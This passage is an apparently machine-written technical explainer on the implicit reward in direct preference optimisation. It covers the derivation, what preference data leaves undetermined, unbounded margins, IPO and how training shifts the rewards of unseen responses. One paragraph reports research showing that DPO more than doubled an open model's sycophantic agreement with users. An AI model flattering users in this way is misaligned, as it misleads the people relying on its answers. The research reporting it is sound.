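# Implicit reward extrapolation in direct preference optimisation

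## What is the implicit reward in DPO, and when is it an extrapolation?

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on judgements about which of two responses to a prompt is better. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed it as a simpler alternative to the established procedure, which first trained one neural network to score responses and then trained the language model to earn high scores. DPO drops the scoring network and adjusts the language model directly on the judgements. Anyone with the models from before and after training can still compute a score for any response to any prompt, based on how much training raised or lowered that response's probability. This score is the implicit reward. It can be computed even for the vast number of responses that nobody has compared, but it is far from clear how meaningful it is for them.

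DPO is now usually one of several training stages. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect training data, says that a pre-trained language model is typically refined with supervised fine-tuning (imitation of good example responses), DPO and reinforcement learning. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), which surveyed ten technical reports on leading systems, reports that developers of image generators have settled on a similar mix.

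### Preference pairs and the two-stage route

A preference pair consists of a prompt x and two responses, one that a rater labelled better (the chosen response) and one that the rater labelled worse (the rejected response). The rater may be a person or another model. To get from such labels to numbers, most methods use a model of paired comparisons that R. A. Bradley and M. E. Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every response has a hidden reward r(x, y) and that a rater prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability

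P(y₁ preferred) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73 and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. The probability depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding 100 to both doesn't change it. Comparisons therefore leave the absolute level of the rewards undetermined.

The two-stage route, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), fits this hidden reward with a network of its own. Engineers take a copy of the language model, add a layer that outputs a single number, and adjust the whole so that σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) comes out high across the preference pairs. The result is an explicit reward model. In the second stage the language model itself, which the literature calls the policy and writes π, generates responses, receives scores from the reward model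 and shifts towards whatever scored well. It maximises

average of r(x, y) over the policy's own responses − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here π_ref is the reference model, a frozen copy of the policy from before this training. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution is from the reference model's, and the constant β controls how strongly that divergence is penalised.

The penalty is there because the reward model can be wrong. It is trained only on the responses in the preference pairs, and its score for any other response depends on how the network generalises. The pairs usually come from the supervised model that also serves as the reference, so the reward model is most accurate on text like that model's. The second stage then searches for text with high scores, whether or not those scores are deserved. Rafailov and colleagues give this as a reason for the KL term, which keeps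 the policy close to the distribution on which the reward model is accurate. DPO drops the reward model but still has this problem. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), an overview of deep learning theory, treats generalisation as the central risk in both approaches, since either can push a policy outside the coverage of the preference data.

### From the reward to the policy and back

The derivation of DPO starts from the same second-stage objective. For a single prompt, the KL term written out in full makes the goal to maximise the average, over the policy's responses, of

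r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)].

Dividing by −β turns this into a minimisation of log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] − r(x, y)/β. The reward can move inside the logarithm, because r/β is the logarithm of exp(r/β), and the expression becomes

log { π(y|x) / [π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)] }.

The denominator is almost a probability distribution over responses, except that its values do not sum to one. Dividing it by its own sum, Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β), repairs that. The sum, which goes by the name of partition function, depends on the prompt and the reference model but not on the policy, so it has no bearing on which policy is best. What remains is the KL divergence between the policy and the repaired distribution. A KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions coincide, and the best policy is therefore

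π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

The optimal policy's probability for each response is the reference model's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. At β = 0.1, one extra unit of reward multiplies a response's probability by e¹⁰, about 22,000, before rescaling.

As a recipe for computing a policy the formula is hopeless, because Z(x) runs over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (the word fragments from which a model builds text), responses of only twenty tokens already give about 10⁹⁴ terms. Rafailov and colleagues used it in the other direction. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

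r(x, y) = β log [π_r(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

The awkward term is still there, but both responses in a preference pair answer the same prompt and so carry the same β log Z(x). The Bradley-Terry model subtracts one reward from the other, and the term cancels. Writing y_w for the chosen response and y_l for the rejected one, and putting the policy in training, π_θ, in the place of the unknown best policy, one arrives at the DPO loss:

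L = −average of log σ( β log [π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log [π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] ).

Each of the two terms inside σ is an implicit reward, r̂(x, y) = β log [π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)], and their difference is the margin. At the start of training the policy equals the reference model, so every implicit reward is zero and the loss on every pair is log 2, about 0.69. Each step then pushes up the log-probability of the chosen response and pushes down that of the rejected response, with a weight equal to the probability that the current rewards give to the wrong ordering. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* shows that the usual code produces the implicit rewards as a by-product, when it adds up a response's token log-probabilities under each model, subtracts the reference model's total from the policy's and multiplies by β.

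This loss keeps the constant β but has no explicit KL penalty. The two-stage method computes that penalty on text the policy generates during training. The original form of DPO generates no text during training and computes its loss only on the responses in the dataset.

*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) proves that any policy is optimal for its own implicit reward, as long as the reference model gives some probability to everything the policy can write. This optimality therefore doesn't show that training went well, because even a badly trained policy is exactly optimal for a bad implicit reward.

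### Three things that go by the name of confidence

A small example with β = 0.1, the default value in the original DPO experiments, shows how the implicit reward differs from the probability of a response. Two responses to the same prompt have these log-probabilities before and after training:

| | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability under the reference model | −40 | −20 |
| Log-probability after training | −35 | −22 |
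| Change | +5 | −2 |
| Implicit reward | 0.5 | −0.2 |

The margin is 0.7, so the implied probability that a rater prefers A is σ(0.7), or about 0.67. Yet the trained model is still roughly 440,000 (e¹³) times more likely to write B than A. Before training, the factor was about 485 million (e²⁰), so training moved the model a long way towards A.

Nothing has gone wrong here. The preference decision in DPO rests on ratios between policy and reference model and not on raw probabilities, as *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) stresses. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, worked out where perfect training would end. If a share α of raters prefers A, then at the optimum

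π(A) / π(B) = [π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)] · [α / (1 − α)]^(1/β).

With α at 0.67 and β at 0.1, the last factor is about 1,100, which matches the drop from 485 million to 440,000. The example therefore describes a perfectly trained model for raters who favour A two to one. Such a model would write A more often than B only if α exceeded 0.88. Most datasets contain a single label per pair, which is weak evidence of whether α is 0.67 or 0.99.

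It is harder to say how often the two orderings disagree in practice. Chen and colleagues found that preference-tuned models of the time gave the chosen response the higher probability in fewer than 60% of pairs. For one DPO model, Zephyr-7B, the figure was 42% on the AlpacaFarm validation set, where perfect training would have reached 99% at the median setting of β. Length explains part of that shortfall, because every additional token lowers a response's total probability and chosen responses tend to be longer. (A in the example might be twice as long as B.) Correcting for length raised the figure to 54%, only slightly above chance.

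In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue instead that the two methods are equivalent only under a condition that real data often violates. They calculated that for 45.5% of pairs, with Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the reference model and β = 0.1, even the exact optimum of the KL-penalised objective would give the rejected response at least as much probability as the chosen one. They acknowledge in an appendix that the algebra of the DPO derivation holds regardless, so the result does not undermine the formula for the implicit reward. The 45.5% also depends on a very small estimate of the true reward gap. In their data, the reward shifts the log-probability ratio by an average of 0.20, while the reference model's own ratios have a standard deviation of 46.69. At β = 0.1, that shift corresponds to a reward gap of 0.02, which under the Bradley-Terry model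 means that raters pick the chosen response 50.5% of the time. Because the gap is so small, the 45.5% is in effect the share of pairs that the reference model already ranked the wrong way round. It is good evidence that reference models often misrank pairs, but weaker evidence about what training on clear preferences could achieve.

People use "the model's confidence" to mean three different quantities, which need separate names. The first is the probability that the model generates a response, π_θ(y|x), which determines what users see. The second is the implied probability that a rater prefers one response to another, σ of the margin. The third is the probability that a response is correct, which neither of the first two measures.

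*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model can learn to prefer correct responses without learning to write them. The researchers trained Pythia-1B, a small language model, on prompts that each describe a graph. The chosen response was a Hamiltonian cycle, a round trip that visits every point of the graph exactly once, and the rejected response was an ordering of the points that fails to form one. On graphs outside the training set, the implicit reward ranked the valid cycle higher in 99.3% of pairs, slightly better than an explicit reward model at 98.0%. But the model did not write a single correct cycle when asked to. Razin and colleagues also prove more generally that a model can rank every correct response above every incorrect one by a margin δ without raising the probability of writing a correct response by more than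 a factor of exp(δ/β). For the margin of 0.7 in the example, that factor is about 1,100, so an answer that starts with a probability of one in a trillion may still have a probability of only about one in a billion after training.

In the graph task, the better response is by construction the correct one, so a high implied preference does indicate correctness. Ordinary preference data does not guarantee this. The developers of OLMo 3, an open language model, built 125,000 of their DPO pairs with a heuristic that labels a large model's response as chosen and a very small model's as rejected. These labels record which model wrote a response, not whether it is true. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) measured how often the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 agrees with a user's view in order to please. The rate more than doubled during DPO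 and stayed high through the reinforcement learning that followed. Training on the heuristic pairs alone also led to more of this behaviour than training on pairs judged by another model. Similarly, the 0.67 in the example at best predicts which response raters would choose, and they may choose a false one.

### Support and extrapolation

Even as a prediction about raters, 0.67 can be supported by very different amounts of evidence. If raters compared A and B, and the pair was in the training data, their labels bear directly on the number. The formula also returns a number when nobody ever compared either response with anything, and the two cases can't be told apart from the number alone.

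The support of a preference dataset is the set of prompts and responses that the data carries information about. Extrapolation means assigning a reward that the data does not determine. In one of the original DPO experiments, for example, Rafailov and colleagues took 25,000 openings of film reviews, sampled four continuations for each and formed all six pairs. For each opening, the data bears on every reward difference among those four continuations, but it contains no comparisons with a fifth.

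The support extends somewhat beyond the pairs that raters compared. If they compared A with B and B with C, the two margins add up to a margin between A and C that nobody measured. Yang and colleagues need a chain of comparisons like this to link the responses to each prompt before they can extend their results from single pairs to the whole policy. A paraphrase of A is a harder case, because it appears in no pair, yet a label on A is surely some evidence about it. How much evidence depends on how one defines similarity between responses, so the support has no sharp boundary and its extent varies with the definition.

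Now suppose that a third response C, which appears in no pair, had a log-probability of −30 both before and after training. Its implicit reward is zero, which still ranks it against the other responses. C beats B with an implied probability of σ(0.2), or 0.55, and loses to A. A theorem in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes this situation, in which a training step leaves the probability of a response outside the support unchanged. That can hold only where updating some responses doesn't affect the others. In a neural network, responses share parameters, so training on other pairs might well raise C's log-probability from −30 to −27. Its implicit reward would then be 0.3, though no comparison justifies the increase.

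Shared parameters also break an assumption in the derivation of DPO, whose closed-form optimum requires a policy that can set the probability of every response independently. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that for a real network, which has far fewer parameters than there are prompts and responses, DPO finds the closest reward that the network can express, where "closest" depends on how often each comparison occurs in the data. The paper's smallest example has three responses with true rewards of 1, 2 and 0, and a policy with one adjustable parameter, which can raise the probability of the first response only by lowering that of the second. Almost all the comparisons are between the first response and the third, so DPO raises the first and thereby lowers the second, although the second is the best of the three. The trained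 policy ends up with a lower average true reward than the reference model. The second response's low implicit reward results from the policy's limited parameters rather than from bad labels, since the argument assumes unlimited data from raters who follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly.

Extrapolation is not the same as error. The graphs on which Pythia-1B ranked cycles so well were new to it, and a preference method that worked only on the responses in its dataset would be of no use to anyone. Nor is extrapolation peculiar to DPO, because an explicit reward model also returns a score for whatever text it receives. One difference is a matter of order. Developers can examine an explicit reward model, or test it on unfamiliar responses, before they train any policy on it, whereas the implicit reward comes into being together with the policy that it describes. (Methods that leave the reference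 model out of the score change this picture again.)

In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues left open the question of how DPO generalises outside its training distribution compared with an explicit reward. In their one test, they gave news articles to models trained to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4 preferred the DPO model's summaries to human-written ones 36% of the time, against 26% for a model trained by the two-stage route. The result was encouraging for DPO, but the test judged only the summaries each model wrote and did not examine the rewards the DPO model assigned to all the summaries it did not write.

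## What does the preference data fix, and what does it leave open?

Shared parameters make it hard to separate what the labels determine from what the network adds. The two can be separated in a simpler policy, a table with one adjustable probability for each response to each prompt, where the only restriction is that the probabilities for a prompt sum to one. Anything the preference data leaves open in this table must be determined in a real model by something else, such as its architecture, its starting point or the course of its training.

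### A loss made of differences

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, wrote the DPO loss in a form that shows how much stays open. Give every combination of a prompt and a response its own position in one very long vector, and enter at each position the change log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x). A preference pair becomes a "query vector" q of the same length, with +1 at the chosen response, −1 at the rejected response and 0 everywhere else. The product of the two vectors is the difference between two entries, and multiplying it by β gives the margin. The loss is then

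L = Σ g( β · qᵢ · (log π − log π_ref) ), summed over the preference pairs i.

With g(z) = −log σ(z), this is DPO. Other choices of g give related methods that have the same structure.

The query vectors form a matrix Q with one row per preference pair and one column per possible prompt and response. The null space of Q is the set of changes to the log-probabilities that leave every margin, and therefore the loss, unchanged. Q has far more columns than rows, so this space has a great many dimensions.

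Two responses to a prompt belong to the same group if a chain of comparisons connects them, and a response that nobody compared is a group of its own. Adding the same amount to the log-probability of every response in a group changes no margin, and any change that leaves every margin the same is a combination of such shifts. The data can therefore fix the ratios of probabilities inside a group, but not the group's total probability.

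In the film-review experiment, the four continuations of an opening form one group, and every other continuation the model could write is in a group of its own. Only three of the six margins within the group of four are independent, because the others follow by addition. With one pair per prompt, a common format, the data fixes a single ratio and leaves every other response open. It fixes nothing for prompts outside the dataset, because raters never compare responses to different prompts.

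Rafailov and colleagues prove that the loss has infinitely many minima that assign probability to unseen responses if some direction in the null space changes only responses in the dataset and every prompt has at least one response that the dataset lacks. The proof starts from a minimum and moves along such a direction to lower the probability of some response in the dataset. The loss stays the same, but the probabilities now sum to less than one. Raising the probability of an unseen response restores the sum to one.

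The second condition is trivial for text. Rafailov and colleagues regard the first as harder to meet, and offer contradictory labels as one way of meeting it. If one label puts y₁ above y₂, another puts y₂ above y₁, and no label involves y₃, the policies (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0, 0, 1) fit equally well, although the second does so only as a limit because the logarithm of zero is undefined. In a free table, however, the first condition holds for any dataset, because lowering a whole group by the same amount is a direction of the required kind. The contradictory labels instead contribute a finite best margin, which unanimous labels do not have.

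*C2-DPO* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from the equation for a single pair. The pair involves two unknown probabilities, but the loss supplies only one constraint. The probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses may therefore both rise or both fall relative to the reference model.

### One comparison, three responses

Suppose a prompt has three responses, y₁, y₂ and y₃, with reference probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and β is 0.1. Many raters compare y₁ with y₂, and 75% of them prefer y₁. Nobody compares y₃ with anything. The loss is lowest when σ(margin) equals 0.75, which requires a margin of log 3, or about 1.10. Because the reference probabilities of y₁ and y₂ are equal, they cancel, and the margin is 0.1 · log [π(y₁)/π(y₂)]. The data therefore fixes π(y₁)/π(y₂) at 3¹⁰, or 59,049, but leaves π(y₃) open.

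| | π(y₁) | π(y₂) | π(y₃) | Margin of y₃ over y₁ | Implied probability that a rater prefers y₃ to y₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0 | 50% |
| First solution | 0.99 | 0.000017 | 0.01 | −0.39 | 40% |
| Second solution | 0.67 | 0.000011 | 0.33 | 0 | 50% |
| Third solution | 0.10 | 0.0000017 | 0.90 | +0.29 | 57% |

All three solutions have a loss of 0.56, the lowest any policy can reach when a quarter of the labels conflict with the rest. But the first almost always writes the response that raters preferred, while the third writes it a tenth of the time, less often than the reference model did. The rest of the time, the third writes something no rater has seen. The solutions' implicit rewards also differ on whether y₃ scores higher or lower than y₁.

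The difference between margins of −0.39 and +0.29 is small only because β is small. The margin goes to minus infinity as π(y₃) approaches zero and to plus infinity as π(y₃) approaches one, while the loss stays the same.

Choosing the solution closest to the reference model would break the tie, but it would not ensure caution about unseen responses. Of all the policies with the lowest loss, the second solution has the smallest KL divergence from the reference. Yet it raises the probability of the unseen response y₃ from 0.20 to 0.33 and gives it the same implicit reward as the winner, y₁. This happens because the policy stays closest to the reference when y₁ and y₃ share the probability lost by y₂ in their original two-to-one ratio.

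*Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (2025) calls this problem likelihood underdetermination and traces it to an oversimplified regulariser. The complete regulariser covers every response and fixes the probability ratios of unseen responses at a common baseline. But computing it exactly requires going through every possible response, so any practical method has to approximate it.

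### How far a chain of comparisons reaches

A model's margins add up along a chain of comparisons, so the data can fix the margins for many pairs that raters never compared directly. This requires enough labels to estimate each link in the chain, and raters whose preferences also add up.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, studied both requirements. Their basic guarantee is that when raters follow the Bradley-Terry model, the training objective with unlimited data recovers the true preference probabilities for almost every pair that the data-collection process produces. The guarantee does not cover pairs that the process never produces, which need a link.

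A long chain of comparisons gives weaker evidence about the margin between the responses at its ends than a short one does. If 100 raters judge a pair and split 75 to 25, the estimated margin has a standard error of about 0.23. Over a chain of ten such pairs, the standard error rises to about 0.73. Comparing more pairs among the same responses helps, because several chains between the same two responses average out some of the error.

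Pukdee and colleagues define a quantity called connectivity. For any two reward functions that the model could represent, they divide the average disagreement between the functions' margins on the training pairs by the difference between the functions across the responses on which the model will be tested. Connectivity is the smallest value this ratio can take. If it is near zero, two rewards can agree on almost all the training comparisons and still disagree about the test responses. Their bound on the estimation error is inversely proportional to connectivity.

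For a free table, the connectivity equals the Fiedler value from graph theory, which is positive only if chains of comparisons link every response to every other. If some groups of responses are unlinked, the connectivity is zero and the bound is infinite, which is the null-space result again. A model with shared features can have positive connectivity without these chains, because comparing two responses also constrains the rewards of other responses with similar features.

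To see whether connectivity matters in practice, Pukdee and colleagues trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public preference datasets. Each model was a linear layer on top of the frozen internal representations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They tested all the models on held-out pairs from one of the datasets, UltraFeedback.

| Training data | Connectivity to the test pairs (×10⁻⁴) | Average margin | Accuracy |
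|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 3.3 | 10.8 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.9 | 10.5 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 15.1 | 8.8 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 9.0 | 11.3 | 82.2% |

HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, which emphasise safety, have large margins but low connectivity to the general-purpose test pairs, and both led to lower accuracy than SHP. But connectivity doesn't fully predict how the datasets rank. UltraFeedback led to higher accuracy than SHP despite its lower connectivity, and PKU-SafeRLHF matched HH-RLHF with about a quarter of the connectivity. Pukdee and colleagues attribute UltraFeedback's lead to its larger margins, which is plausible, but four datasets aren't enough to separate the effects of margins and connectivity. In their experiments on synthetic data, accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but not always good when it was high.

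### Would an explicit reward model close the gap?

Fitting an explicit reward model leaves the same null space, because the fit also depends only on differences between rewards. The two-stage route is therefore not obviously safer. For the second stage, developers have typically used a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) argued in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* that the two-stage route is safer. According to their theorem, every policy obtainable by fitting a reward model and then running PPO also minimises the DPO loss, but some policies that minimise the DPO loss can't be obtained that way.

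The first half of the proof relies on the correspondence between rewards and policies. Suppose a reward model fits the labels as well as possible, and PPO finds the exact optimum for it. The implicit reward of that policy equals the explicit reward, up to a constant for each prompt. The policy therefore has the same margins as the reward model, so it also minimises the DPO loss.

Xu and colleagues use an example with three responses to show that a policy can minimise the DPO loss even though PPO can't produce it. The only label prefers y₁ to y₂. The reference model gives y₁ and y₂ a probability of 0.5 each and y₃ a probability of zero. The DPO loss reaches its minimum whenever the probability of y₂ is zero, so the policy (0.1, 0, 0.9) minimises it. PPO can't produce this policy because its optimum multiplies each reference probability by a factor that depends on the reward, which leaves y₃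 at zero.

The contrast arises only because the reference model gives y₃ a probability of exactly zero. Suppose it gives y₃ a probability of one in a million instead, with β at 0.1. The policy (0.1, 0, 0.9) is now the exact optimum for an explicit reward that puts y₃ about 1.5 above y₁. No label involves y₃, so a reward model with this error still fits the data well, and PPO run to its optimum would also give y₃ a probability of 0.9. The usual language model never assigns a probability of exactly zero, because it computes its token probabilities with an exponential function. With free tables and exact optimisation, the two sets of policies are therefore the same. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, state the general result that DPO and RLHF have the same optimal policies as long as some finite reward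 minimises the Bradley-Terry loss. In the worked example, PPO would return each of the three solutions for a different reward model, and the three reward models fit the data equally well.

PPO and DPO may still differ in practice. If y₃ has a reference probability of 10⁻⁴⁰, which is unremarkable for a text of a hundred tokens, an explicit reward model would have to rate it more than 9 points above y₁ to produce the same policy. PPO would also have to sample y₃ before it could reinforce it. DPO requires neither, because its updates can raise the probability of y₃ as a side effect of training on other responses. Xu and colleagues emphasise that PPO generates responses outside the dataset and applies the KL penalty to them, but in their synthetic experiment the explicit reward model also overrated responses that the data did not cover. Their case for PPO is therefore stronger as an argument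 about how training proceeds than as a theorem about what the data permits.

### Margins without an upper limit

The margins within a group have had definite values so far because raters disagreed. If a pair shares no responses with other pairs and a share α of its labels favours the chosen response, the margin that minimises the loss is log [α/(1 − α)]. This is 1.10 for a share of 75%, 2.20 for 90%, 4.60 for 99% and infinite for 100%. The loss on a unanimous pair is log(1 + e^(−margin)), which keeps falling towards zero as the margin grows but never reaches it at any finite margin.

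A pair with a single label is always unanimous, so its optimal margin under the DPO loss is infinite. A pair with a hundred unanimous labels has the same optimal margin, although its labels are much stronger evidence. If only 99 of the 100 raters had agreed, the optimal margin would be finite, and therefore smaller than that of the pair with one label.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues pointed out that an infinite margin requires the rejected response to have zero probability, however large the KL penalty coefficient β is. Their example is a response that 80% of raters would prefer, so that the true margin is 1.39. With three labels, there is a 51% chance that all three favour it, which makes the target infinite. With one label, the target is always infinite, and there is a 20% chance that it favours the wrong response.

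They also ran a small tabular experiment with three responses. Each pair appeared once in the dataset, and the labels formed a consistent ranking. After 18,000 training steps, DPO had put essentially all the probability on the top-ranked response at every setting of β. This collapse can happen with ordinary datasets too, because in a small dataset some response will nearly always have won every comparison it took part in, or lost every one.

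Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, show that a policy can approach the minimum of the DPO loss while almost never writing the chosen responses. They assume a tabular policy, whose probabilities can be set freely, and a dataset in which each response appears in only one pair and each pair has one label. The loss depends only on the margin between the two responses in each pair, and minimising it drives every margin to infinity. This happens if the total probability of all rejected responses goes to zero while every chosen response keeps some probability, however little. The policy can therefore put nearly all its probability on text outside the dataset. According to Fisch and colleagues, β can slow the approach to such a policy but not change the end point.

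Real training stops long before any margin becomes infinite, and a margin's size at that point depends on the learning rate, the number of passes through the data and how easily the network can tell the two responses apart. Even for a pair in the training set, the direction of the margin comes from the label. Its size may reflect little more than how long training lasted, so a margin of 6 on a pair with one label is not supported by twice as much evidence as a margin of 3.

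An explicit reward model has the same infinite target. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that developers avoid the problem in practice because they regularise the reward model, which therefore underfits the labels, and the policy inherits this restraint. They did not test the explanation, since their experiments compared only methods without an explicit reward model. (The remedy that Fisch and colleagues propose, reward distillation, also relies on the finite scores of an explicit reward model.)

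The alternative that Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues developed is called IPO, for identity preference optimisation. It replaces the logistic loss with a squared error,

( log [π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)] − log [π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)] − 1/(2β) )²,

so that each label has a finite target. At β = 0.1, the difference between the two log-ratios should be 5, which means that training multiplies the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one by about 148 and then stops. In units of reward, the target is a margin of one half at every value of β. If there are only two responses, with equal reference probabilities and unanimous labels, IPO gives the better one a probability of 0.51 at β = 10, 0.62 at β = 1 and 0.993 at β = 0.1. DPO would give it a probability of 1 in all three cases.

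IPO makes β effective again, but its margins still don't measure the amount of evidence. If a hundred raters split 75 to 25 on a pair, its margin is 0.25, because the opposing labels pull the average target down. A pair with only one label gets a margin of 0.5. The weaker evidence still produces the larger margin, but it is only twice as large, whereas under DPO it could grow without limit.

IPO also leaves the rewards of unseen responses open. In an appendix, Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues take three responses with equal reference probabilities and never sample the third for comparison. Any policy with the right ratio between the first two minimises the loss, whatever probability it gives the third. Their proof that IPO has a single optimum requires the comparisons to cover everything the reference model can write, which no preference dataset for open-ended text comes close to doing. *How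 Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) similarly assumes, in its analysis of IPO, that the sampling strategy and the reference policy both give every response a non-zero probability.

SLiC-HF, another relative of DPO, replaces the logistic function with max(0, 1 − margin). This loss is zero for every margin of 1 or more, so it does not fix the exact margin even for pairs in the data.

### When raters' preferences add up

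The remaining requirement for a chain is that preferences be additive. Suppose raters pick the better of two responses 75% of the time, however much better it is, and they prefer A to B, B to C and A to C. Their ranking is consistent. But if a dataset contains only the first two comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model adds two margins of log 3 and predicts that raters will pick A over C 90% of the time, instead of 75%. The training loss doesn't reveal the error, because both observed margins fit exactly.

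*Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* provides a measure of this failure. Let f(y, y′) be the true log-odds that a rater prefers y to y′. For any three responses, go round the triangle and add up

f(y₁, y₂) + f(y₂, y₃) + f(y₃, y₁).

If each log-odds is a difference between two rewards, every reward appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and the sum is zero. For the raters in the example, this sum is log 3 + log 3 − log 3, or 1.10. The triangle-curl is the average squared sum over randomly drawn triples of responses. The paper proves that it is zero exactly when preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, apart from exceptions that have probability zero. In that case, we can infer the margin of an uncompared pair from a chain, provided that the individual links are accurate. If the triangle-curl is not zero, at least some chains give wrong margins, and a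 larger network can't correct them because no assignment of rewards to responses matches the preferences.

The theorem excludes pairs on which raters always agree, because the log-odds of the preference are then infinite, and it assumes that both responses in a pair come from the same distribution. It also concerns the preferences raters would express over all pairs, including pairs they were never asked about.

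A small effect on the average loss can hide a large error in a particular inference. The paper shows that the triangle-curl adds at most 1/24 of its value to the lowest loss that a flexible enough reward can reach. For the raters who are right 75% of the time, this is about 0.05, on top of an unavoidable loss of 0.56, but the inference about A and C was wrong by 15 percentage points.

When preferences don't follow the Bradley-Terry model, the fitted rewards also depend on which pairs the raters compared. Pukdee and colleagues prove that training finds the Bradley-Terry model closest to the true preferences, weighting each pair by how often it occurs in the data. With the same raters, comparing only neighbours in the ranking gives implied preferences of 75%, 75% and 90%. Comparing all three pairs equally often gives 68%, 68% and 82%, and then none of the three matches the raters' true preferences.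 More labels of the same kind would not correct these errors. In a simulation by Pukdee and colleagues with about 131,000 comparisons, the average error in the predicted preference probabilities was 0.028 when preferences followed the Bradley-Terry model and 0.066 when they did not.

Preferences are additive by construction when one source writes all the chosen responses and another writes all the rejected ones, independently of each other for a given prompt. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the resulting labels fit a Bradley-Terry model exactly, with a reward equal to the logarithm of the ratio of the first source's probability for a response to the second's. The heuristic pairs used for OLMo 3, with a large model and a very small one as the two sources, roughly match this description. Chains are then trustworthy, but the reward they extend measures how much more typical a text is of the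 large model than of the small one. If someone produced the chosen response by editing the rejected one, the two are not independent, and the Bradley-Terry model may not fit the data.

Whether chains can be trusted for ordinary human judgements is an empirical question that is hard to answer from existing data. Measuring the sum around a triangle requires reliable preference probabilities for all three sides, and therefore several labels per side. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* leaves the construction of an estimator to future work. A dataset with one pair per prompt contains no triangles or chains, so any reward the trained model gives to a third response comes from the parameters that the responses share.

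## How does a training step change the reward of an unseen response?

Because a language model's responses share parameters, a training step on one preference pair also changes the rewards of responses that are not in the preference data. If each response instead had its own independent entry in a table, the step would change only the pair's two entries, apart from the rescaling that keeps the probabilities summing to one. Razin and colleagues derived the direction and size of the change in an unseen response's reward, for both implicit and explicit rewards.

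An implicit reward model tends to rank new responses less accurately than an explicit one, even when both start from the same network and learn from the same pairs with the same loss. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) was an early report of this pattern.

### One network with two ways to read off a reward

A language model has two parts. The larger one, the backbone, turns the text so far into a long vector of numbers, the hidden representation h. The smaller one is a matrix U with one row for each token in the vocabulary. The inner product of a token's row with h is that token's score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

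π(v | text so far) = exp(U_v · h) / Σ exp(U_w · h), summed over all tokens w.

The denominator is the normaliser.

An explicit reward model replaces the unembedding matrix U with a single vector u and computes the reward from the hidden representation at the end of the prompt and response, r(x, y) = u · h(x, y). An implicit reward model keeps U and sums β times the log-probability ratio of each response token, computed from the representation of the text before that token.

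Suppose training takes one step of gradient descent, with learning rate η, on a pair with prompt x, chosen response y_w and rejected response y_l. To first order, the reward of some other response ȳ to some other prompt x̄ changes by

Δr(x̄, ȳ) ≈ η g · ∇r(x̄, ȳ) · [∇r(x, y_w) − ∇r(x, y_l)],

where g is the probability that the current rewards give to the wrong ordering of the pair, and ∇r is the gradient of a reward with respect to the trained parameters. The unseen response gains reward if its gradient is more closely aligned with that of the chosen response than with that of the rejected one. This formula holds for both kinds of reward, which differ only in their gradients.

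To get gradients that a person can interpret, Razin and colleagues froze the backbone and let training change only u or U. The gradient of an explicit reward is then just the hidden representation, so

Δr(x̄, ȳ) = η g · h(x̄, ȳ) · [h(x, y_w) − h(x, y_l)].

The change in an unseen response's reward does not depend directly on its individual tokens. If pre-training has given two differently worded responses similar representations, a training step that raises the reward of one also raises the reward of the other.

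### When similar words compete

For an implicit reward, each token contributes a gradient of its own. If token v follows a text with representation h, the gradient of its log-probability with respect to U is (e_v − π) hᵀ. Here e_v is a vector with a 1 at token v and 0 elsewhere, and π is the vector of all the next-token probabilities. Inserting this into the first-order formula pairs every position k in the unseen response with every position l in the training responses:

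Δr(x̄, ȳ) ≈ η g β² · [ Σ ρ_kl(y_w) · (h_k · h_l) − Σ ρ_kl(y_l) · (h_k · h_l) ].

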